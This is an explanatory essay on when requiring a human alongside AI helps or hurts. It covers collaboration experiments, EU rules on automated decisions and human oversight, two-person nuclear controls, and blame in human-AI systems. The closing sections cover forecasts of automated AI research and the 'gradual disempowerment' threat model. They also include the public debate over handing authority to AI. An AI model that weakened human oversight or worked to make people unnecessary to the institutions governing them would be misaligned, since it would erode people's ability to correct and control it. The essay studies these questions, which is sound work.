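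Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings, and in all of them assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies published up to June 2025, but only ten qualified, and the estimates were very uncertain. Most of these trials also used written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the relevant facts, so they did not measure a doctor's ability to notice that a patient is hiding something.

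### Stock orders, leaflets and code

An experiment on ordering stock gave the opposite result, and it also compared a required human with an optional one. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people play a game in which they restocked a product over many periods. In one version the AI recommended each order and explained it, but the player entered the final number, so the player was a required partner. In another the AI placed the orders, and the player could offer strategic guidance every four periods. On a standardised measure of profit:

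| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Player decides, with the AI's advice | 0.534 |
| AI alone | 0.482 |
| AI decides, with optional guidance from the player | 0.464 |

People helped most when the AI misread the situation, for instance by not noticing that a shipment had been lost. The player could only offer occasional guidance and could not stop a particular order, so the experiment doesn't show how a veto would have compared. Baek and colleagues also used fast, cheap models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger one might have noticed the lost shipments itself.

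People who are less accurate than an AI can sometimes outperform it when they have its advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker alone matched the AI's 85 per cent accuracy, but all of them did better with its advice, and some exceeded 85 per cent. When others could see their reliance on the AI, about a quarter of those who would have exceeded 85 per cent no longer did. A company that publishes how often each clerk agrees with the agent might therefore push clerks to reject good advice.

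In writing tasks, the benefit of working together may be saving time. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians produced leaflets about jaw disorders. Those who corrected AI drafts took 5.1 minutes per leaflet, while those who wrote their own took 18.5, and the results were equally accurate. The AI alone took less than ten seconds, but its uncorrected drafts were less accurate.

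Results for creative work also depend on who judges it. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated research proposals by human-AI pairs 0.13 points higher than those by pairs of humans, while a human panel found no difference.

Records from ordinary work are harder to interpret than experiments. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that people did not intervene in 58 per cent of the code changes proposed by GitHub's coding agent. For most kinds of change, projects accepted the agent's proposals more often when somebody had intervened. That may be because people improved the code, or because they stepped in only when a change was worth saving.

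### Tasks built for two

Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone, because those tasks have no solo score to compare with the team's. A partner matters most for such tasks, and some researchers design them on purpose.

For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) wrote programming tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and undocumented old code, plus enough tedious work to make doing everything by hand impractical. The AI models alone solved 0.67 per cent of the tasks, while 45 experienced programmers solved 18.89 per cent without AI and 31.11 per cent with it.

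The models scored near zero by design, because Luo and colleagues kept a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5 per cent of its trial versions and the other leading models each solved at most 10 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that AI helped the programmers, but it can't establish how much real programming needs both a person and AI. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now solve many of these tasks alone.

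A kitchen's layout can create a more lasting need for a partner. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) built the research version of Overcooked, the soup-making game that Biswas and colleagues later used. In its "forced coordination" kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving point, so neither can serve a soup alone, however skilled they are.

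Developers often train an agent for a cooperative game by having it play with copies of itself. The copies develop habits that suit each other. For example, one may always leave onions at the left end of the counter because the other always collects them there. A human who looks for them at the right end breaks the routine, and the agent may just wait. In a cooperative game, both players lose when one does something unexpected, whereas in a competitive game such as chess, an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier.

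Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way did very well with each other. When paired with a computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. They also did worse when paired with real people, though the gap was smaller. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner did.

Later researchers trained agents with more varied partners, but varying the partners' skill or routine was not enough. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a human wanted to make tomato soup, and an agent trained with varied partners kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent had trained with partners who made onion soup in different ways, but none who preferred tomatoes.

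*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports more success. Its agent, CoMeDi, learned several conventions for sharing the work. In a ring-shaped kitchen, 25 human players scored higher on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, which was not true of any of the other three agents. The margin was barely statistically significant, and one cook can make soup alone in that kitchen, so the result may not carry over to forced coordination.

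In the forced-coordination kitchen, one cook alone scores zero, so there is no point in comparing the team with the AI alone. The useful comparison is between different partners for the AI, including a second AI. Agents trained with copies of themselves cook very well together, so the second cook does not have to be human.

### Real users and simulated ones

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) is a framework for testing agents on tasks where users have their own preferences. An agent and a user work together to plan travel, analyse a table of data or write a survey of earlier research, and either can act without waiting for a turn. In one version, a language model plays the user. For the other, the researchers looked for people who needed the work done. Among completed tasks, agents that collaborated with real users generally produced better results than agents that worked alone.

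Of the later systems, REVOIR, the question-asking system described earlier, was tested only with users played by language models, while the Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero was tested with real players. Simulated users are cheap and make tests easy to repeat, but they lack much of what makes people difficult to work with. A simulated traveller can state its preferences whenever the agent asks because they are written into its instructions, but a real traveller may not discover a dislike of early flights until the plan includes one. Real users also get tired, overlook plausible mistakes and stop answering.

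Using similar language models as both agent and user can also repeat the mistake of training Overcooked agents with copies of themselves. The two models may understand each other's phrasing and share assumptions in ways a person wouldn't, making the agent look like a better collaborator than it is. In Carroll and colleagues' results, the advantage of training for human partners was smaller with real people than with the model of them, so tests with simulated users may also overstate the size of effects.

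### When requiring a person lowers accuracy

If accuracy is all that matters and the agent is more accurate alone than with the clerk, the company should stop asking the clerk to settle every case. It could still keep the clerk to handle doubtful invoices, or to supply facts the agent lacks, such as whether there is a dispute with the supplier. Most experiments give the human and the AI the same information, so they are a poor guide to jobs in which people have information the AI lacks.

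In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI teams that divided up the work did better than other teams, whether compared with humans alone or with the better of the human and the AI working alone. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

A hospital might instead include the AI's suggestions in the treatment plan by default and let the doctor override any of them by striking it out. Wu and colleagues' calculation suggests that this could work, but they did not test it on doctors, who might leave in a harmful suggestion that they would not have written themselves.

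Some researchers reject the comparison with AI alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it, which also fits rules that require human oversight. This comparison is reasonable for a hospital that isn't allowed to let the AI act alone, but it is less helpful to the people who write those rules, because they need to know how many wrong diagnoses the requirement causes.

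A better reply is that accuracy counts all errors equally. A clerk who makes more mistakes than the agent can still be worth waiting for if the agent's mistakes do more harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make this argument for radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be disastrous.

The argument depends on people catching the most serious errors, and a company can't assume they will, since the testers let through most of the planted dangerous commands. The company would have to score the team by how serious its errors are as well as how many it makes.

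A company may also require a person so that somebody is accountable for the decision, even if accuracy suffers. It can still measure how much accuracy it loses. In the kidney trial, when doctors gave the final answer, there were about 20 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 cases than with GPT-5 alone.

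## Legal duties to involve a person, and who is responsible

Two European Union laws restrict a company's choice of whether its AI must work with a person, even if the AI is more accurate alone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits the decisions a machine may make by itself. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively.

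Neither law would normally require the clerk in the payments example. The GDPR protects individuals, so it doesn't cover an ordinary payment to another company, and paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But if the company also sells to individuals and uses AI to decide which of them can pay later, the GDPR may restrict that decision because it relies on personal data and can seriously affect someone. The AI Act also classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

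### Decisions made only by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

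The company can therefore comply either by having an employee take part in every credit decision, or by using one of the exceptions and having an employee step in when a customer asks. Under the second option, if a rejected customer never asks, a person might never look at the case.

The leading judgment on where automated decisions begin is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

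According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice held that when a lender relies this heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, applicants could not get a proper explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it would not have made the decision, and the bank generally could not because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

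Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and people don't have to invoke the prohibition individually. The Court left the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception. It did not itself find that SCHUFA broke the law, although Chiodo and colleagues describe the judgment that way.

The Court did not examine what any bank employee did with a score, but its reasoning suggests that placing an employee between the score and the customer may not take the score outside Article 22. By Baum and Laux's causal test, an employee who must sign every loan is in the loop even if the employee always follows the score. The Court looked at how much the score determines the outcome, which is closer to what Douer and Meyer measure. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. The same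 score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among several.

How often a credit officer agrees with the scores can't show whether the officer judged each case or rubber-stamped it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Under British guidance, as Chiodo and colleagues describe it, the reviewer should weigh up and interpret the output before applying it. An officer who sees only a score can't do that, so the company would also have to supply the customer's file.

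Chiodo and colleagues would go further and have the system question the lender while it calculates the score, for example about whether the applicant's postcode is relevant or what to use in place of a missing credit history. They argue that an employee can't answer such questions by automatically agreeing, but concede that a fixed procedure might be able to answer them all. An employee can also settle on a standard answer to each one. It would probably help more if the officer knew something the score leaves out, such as the applicant's new job, and had the authority to act on it.

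Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision that would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until the talks finish.

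### Effective oversight, and two people for a face match

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These abilities mostly amount to an optional override, and Article 14 does not generally require the system to wait for human input.

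Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both are therefore required partners in any police action based on the match.

The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If the two judge independently, they both confirm only 1 per cent of false matches. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, they both confirm 5.5 per cent.

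EU or national lawmakers can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the rule if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption is large because authorities have most reason to use the technology in these areas.

None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

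| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for listed uses such as remote biometric identification and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A police force that installs face recognition in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply with the two-person check.

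### When the required person is also the overseer

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 does. The wording of Article 22 requires only that a person take part in the decision, which could include someone who rubber-stamps it, whereas Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this difference, because a lender can no longer rely on the mere presence of another decision-maker after the score. Their main point still holds, because a law can require a person's involvement without ensuring that the person provides oversight.

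Baum and Laux also hold that overseers, as such, are never a necessary link in the process they oversee. The AI Act's two-person check fits this view awkwardly, because it is a required confirmation that appears in Article 14, the Act's article on human oversight. Baum and Laux are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, and they could reply that the two checkers are gates while the rest of Article 14 provides for oversight. Even so, a lawyer shouldn't assume that "oversight" in the Act always means an optional override.

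One person can hold both roles. The clerk who supplies budget codes and approves transfers may also be the only person able to notice that the agent has started misreading one supplier's invoices. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable, but warn that people who are part of a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it. The clerk has approved every misread invoice, so reporting the problem means admitting to having missed it. A clerk who has relied on the agent all month may also be slow to suspect a mistake.

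They propose two remedies:

- **Layers.** The company divides oversight among people at different levels. The clerk watches individual payments, somebody else reviews the overall pattern, and a third person checks that everyone follows the rules.
- **Visible disagreement.** The system compares the clerk's judgements with an independent benchmark and points out where they differ, which may interrupt the habit of agreeing with the agent.

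Suppose a clerk approves 900 payments a month, five of them wrong, and an accountant provides a second layer of checking by carefully rechecking 50 chosen at random. The accountant has about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong payment in a given month, and about a 97 per cent chance over a year. The company will almost certainly learn that the clerk misses errors, but most of the wrongly paid money will have gone by then.

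The benchmark's weakness is that it must come from an independent source, which rules out a second copy of the agent. Baum and Laux concede that neither remedy removes the tension between the roles.

Chiodo and colleagues, however, argue that people can protect others' interests better when a system needs more input from them. They don't discuss Baum and Laux, but their argument suggests that a clerk who handles the codes and delivery slips would oversee payments better than an accountant who sees only totals. Bainbridge's warning that supervisors lose their skills also supports close involvement, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that the required role brings engagement and familiarity.

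For payments, someone close to the work and someone further from it seem to catch different problems. The clerk may know that a supplier's van never arrived. The accountant, who has no past approvals to defend, is better placed to ask why the clerk approved 300 payments in ten minutes. A firm too small to employ both could pay an outside bookkeeper to recheck a sample of payments every month.

### Two people to launch a missile

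Governments require human participation as a safeguard for nuclear weapons. Under the American two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain of its components, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In the control centres for land-based missiles, two officers must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to operate, so that crew cannot launch if either officer refuses or collapses.

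Requiring a second officer applies the same idea as the separation of functions in a finance department. The officers have to judge only whether the order is genuine, not whether a war is wise. The rule protects against a disturbed or disloyal officer, who would need an accomplice. It fails if the second officer always copies the first. If the second officer is absent, the rule still prevents action, whereas a veto would not, because nobody would be there to use it.

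The case for waiting is also much stronger than it is for invoices, since an unauthorised launch could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. But military planners also worry that a surprise attack might kill everyone who can authorise retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

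The two-person rule covers those who handle nuclear weapons and carry out orders, but not the American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

Several governments have promised to keep people in the chain of decisions:

- In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment the same year.
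- In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

None of these is a treaty with inspections, and outsiders would struggle to verify what a country's command system does when nobody responds.

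The promises also differ in how much of the process they cover. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and said so in his report. If an AI had done his job and reported an attack to the leadership, a human would still have controlled the decision to launch, as Biden and Xi's statement requires, but would have had only minutes to question the AI's conclusion. The American commitment of 2022 is stronger because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

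### Who gets the blame

The launch officers' role is demanding but clearly defined. Many people who work with automated systems have a vaguer role, and can find out what others expected of them only after something goes wrong. The nearest human may then be blamed for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, because the human protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may stay in use as a result.

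Chiodo and colleagues use the Uber crash as an example and conclude that the law failed to hold the company accountable at all. Prosecutors charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber, which had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking. The conclusion goes a little too far, because Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family. The operator was inattentive and partly at fault, but may still have taken more than a fair share of the blame.

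Requiring approval can make this more likely. If a forged invoice gets paid, the record shows that nobody stopped it when the clerk has only a veto, but that the clerk approved it when approval is required. Suppose the company gave the clerk 300 invoices an hour, or twelve seconds each, and the screen left out the supplier's new bank account. The record would then show who approved the payment, but not who could reasonably have prevented the loss.

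Both European laws place some responsibility on companies, whether or not an individual reviewer made a mistake. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data must comply and be able to show that it does. The AI Act places duties on those who build high-risk systems, and requires those who use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. These duties don't settle every claim for compensation, and a court hearing a negligence case may still have to work out who caused the harm.

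### Do more exchanges hide who was responsible?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that assigning responsibility for a failure becomes harder as a person and a machine exchange more questions and answers. Each exchange makes the result easier to explain because it reveals an intermediate step, but it also adds another point at which either party could have caused the failure. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

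The payments example can test the claim. Suppose a thief posing as a supplier sends the company a €9,000 invoice. In the approval version, the agent matches it to a real order and the clerk approves the transfer. It is clear who did what, but not why the agent accepted the invoice.

In a version with more exchanges, the agent first asks the clerk three questions:

- The name on the invoice differs slightly from the name on the order. Is this the same supplier?
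- The bank account is new, and an email confirms the change. Should the payment go there?
- The amount is 8 per cent above the order. Is that acceptable?

The clerk answers yes each time, and the thief gets the money. The company can now explain much better how that happened, but the blame could lie with any of three answers instead of one. Chiodo and colleagues doubt that a log of the exchanges would settle who is responsible, because each answer changes what the agent does next and each question changes how the clerk sees the case.

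Good records would help settle who was responsible. If the company has kept the same version of the agent, the documents it read and every screen it displayed, it can rerun the case with one answer changed. It might find that a "no" about the amount would only have cut the payment to €8,333 and sent it to the same thief, while a "no" about the name or the account would have stopped it. The saved screens might also show that the confirming email came from an address the company had never dealt with, and that the agent's question left this out. Much of the responsibility would then lie with whoever designed that question, though the clerk would share it if the company had told the clerk to phone suppliers about every new account.

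However, the company can't rerun the clerk's part of the exchange. The clerk may have been more willing to accept the new account after just confirming the supplier's name. Asking the clerk afterwards won't help much, because the clerk now knows the invoice was forged. Long exchanges also have too many combinations of answers to test, and changing one answer at a time would miss failures that depend on several answers together.

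More exchanges do make causes harder to trace, but how much harder depends on what the company records, so "unavoidable" seems too strong. In the approval version, the payment is easy to attribute to the clerk partly because the record contains little else, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. That version's advantage is therefore smaller than it looks. A company can also assign some responsibility in advance, for example by making one named person answerable for every change to a supplier's bank details, however many questions the agent asks.

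For cases in which nobody can establish the cause, Chiodo and colleagues look to British judgments about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and doctors could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk, and sometimes divided the damages in proportion to how long the victim had worked for each. Parliament later let victims claim the full amount from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

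This would stop a software supplier from escaping liability just because nobody can separate its part in the harm from the clerk's. But critics object that the judges relied on public policy more than legal principle, and the comparison with AI is also imperfect. The employers had all exposed workers to the same substance, so a court could compare them by how long each had done so. A misleading question, an excessive workload and a careless click have no such common measure. Courts would have to judge how much each had raised the risk, and good records would help with that too.

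Records can also make the clerk's position worse. The log lists every answer under the clerk's name but may omit the agent's reasons for asking. A fair log would also include what the agent displayed, what it left out, and how many other requests were waiting. The AI Act's minimum log for remote biometric identification falls short of this. It must identify the people who verified a match and include the image or other input that produced the match, but it need not record how long they had to check it.

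## Whether people will remain necessary

The clerk who knows the budget codes is necessary only until the agent has them, but a rule requiring human approval can remain in force however much the agent improves. In chess, the need for a human partner's skill has already disappeared.

### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

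Kasparov also described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Mixed teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners, two American amateurs using three computers, were good at choosing which positions the programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good way of working with a machine could beat a strong computer.

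People still dispute when this advantage ended. In a 2013 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed to a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts who suspected that it already had. But Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that human-computer teams had won 53 games in that year's main open tournament, while programs alone had won 42. Those totals are weak evidence either way, since they depend on how many games each group played and against whom. The advantage in ordinary timed games therefore most likely ended in the mid-2010s. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, some still believe that a skilled person adds something, but this is hard to test because nearly all top games end in draws.

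A human partner whose skill stays the same can stop being useful as the program improves. Suppose a program finds the best move in 90 of every 100 positions, and its partner corrects half of the ten mistakes but spoils 3 per cent of the good moves. The partner corrects five moves and spoils 2.7 on average, so the team does better than the program alone. If a later program finds the best move in 99 positions, the same partner corrects half a move on average and spoils about three, so the team does worse than the program alone.

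The clerk may remain necessary for longer than the human chess partner did. In chess, both players can see the whole board and the rules fix the goal, but the clerk may know about a dispute that isn't mentioned in any document the agent can read.

The world chess champion is still a person, because tournaments forbid players from consulting computers. The rule has remained as programs have improved, since spectators want to see what people can do.

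### How far AI development still needs people

AI research matters more to this question than most other work, because AI that could do it alone might soon learn to do many other jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating parts of it. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article about the report. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the production code. Both figures can be true because an engineer may redirect an agent that then writes nearly every line.

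The 88 per cent appears to be everything except the changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent. The share of delegated changes rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. It will reach half in about spring 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to show which is more likely.

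A person also checks every change before release, including fully delegated ones, so every released change requires a person under the causal test. Better models could shrink the 88 per cent, but the final check would remain unless the company decided to remove it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also remain weak at research judgement, and that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

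The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much of the remaining need for people to end soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

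Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

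A forecast that depends so heavily on one rough estimate could easily change again, and the group has moved its dates in both directions before. In December 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his prediction back to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave earlier dates for AI that can replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

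A company with superhuman AI researchers could also still get better results by keeping some of its human staff. AI researchers count as superhuman when a company would rather have them and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition does not compare AI alone with AI and people together. In chess, the amateurs won with three computers at least eight years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. But AI that can do all white-collar work better than top experts would leave much less for a human partner to add.

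People inside the companies disagree too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself. But most researchers interviewed for a report by Gladstone AI, including some at Google DeepMind, expected such AI within three to twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credits self-improvement for the recent leap in its models' abilities but says Google will keep human oversight. If it does, Google's researchers may become required partners mainly because of a rule.

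### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Losing a job to a machine is a familiar worry. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that if AI replaced people throughout society, they could also lose their influence over the institutions that govern them. In outline:

1. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
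2. Being needed gives people power beyond their formal rights. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in how a government spends their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more tasks, organisations that use it gain an advantage over those that don't. Each has a reason to replace people, even if nobody wants the overall result.
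4. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Citizens may still vote, but they have less power to defend their votes if a government ignores them.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Firms that employ almost nobody can spend their profits on influencing laws, for example, and AI-written media can change what voters want.
6. People may eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

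People could become unnecessary even if every AI system did what it was told. For example, every payments agent could pay exactly the invoices its company wanted paid, and every government system could follow its minister's instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists disagree about what oil does to such states. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross argued that oil has made authoritarian governments more durable since the 1970s. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, officials and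 soldiers, and AI might replace them in those roles too.

Critics can also point to pensioners, who do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so a government that abandoned the old would anger the people whose work it still needs. If it needed hardly anyone's work, that protection would be much weaker.

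Economists can object that people will still find work even if AI does everything better, because computing power is limited and its owners will use it where it is most valuable. This principle, called comparative advantage, gives people a reason to trade with the owners of AI, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If software can do an hour of a clerk's work for €1, nobody has a reason to pay a clerk much more than that. People could instead live on the profits from shares in AI companies, but only if they owned shares and governments kept enforcing their claims.

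A more hopeful objection is that people will have AI too. If everyone's AI faithfully served them, they could use it to notice the danger, organise and negotiate. But companies and governments would also have AI that served them, probably with far more computing power. Better advice also doesn't remove the pressure in the third step, since a company may understand the danger and still replace its staff because its rivals have replaced theirs. Governments have overcome such pressure before, for instance by banning child labour, but they still needed their citizens then.

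The fourth step is the most uncertain. Nobody knows how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from laws, habits and powerful people's concern for others. If most of it comes from being needed, people could lose a very large share of their influence when they are no longer needed, and a government would have to act while its citizens still had enough influence to make it do so.

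### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees think people will, and should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control. Shortly before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing "all agency and control" would be a terrible trade even for a cure for cancer. Neither named Anthropic.

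Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that neither would be legitimate even if it made better decisions. He distinguished both from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek.

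Amodei's critics can cite his own words. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recounts that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would become leaders and give people orders. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant particular medical or driving decisions. The earlier prediction is harder to reconcile with it, though he could have predicted that outcome without wanting it.

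There is a serious case for handing some decisions to AI. In the kidney trial, doctors who had the final say gave the right diagnosis much less often than GPT-5 did alone. A patient who wants to get better has reason to let the more accurate party decide. But a government also has to be accountable to the people it governs, which accuracy doesn't ensure.

The distinction between doing jobs and governing holds for any single job. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't govern its passenger. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the problem comes from the combined effect of AI doing many jobs. A company could sincerely oppose government by AI while selling products that made governments less dependent on their citizens. This applies equally to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei made a related complaint about unnamed chief executives who say that AI should be "just a tool" but don't build their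 products any differently.

He also said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that people may want to limit such work, but he didn't say where to set the limits. Yet in its filing to sell shares, the company stated that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next.

### Keeping people necessary by rule

If people's abilities no longer make them necessary, a law could still require their involvement. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy. Such a law could preserve some of the power that people now get from being needed. If every eviction or arrest required a human official's consent, a government that wanted to persecute a minority would still have to persuade many officials to take part.

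If an army no longer needs soldiers, a rule requiring them is a weaker protection than the need was, because the government can repeal the rule. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, such a rule works best against mistakes and individual wrongdoers, and is least dependable against whoever has the authority to change it.

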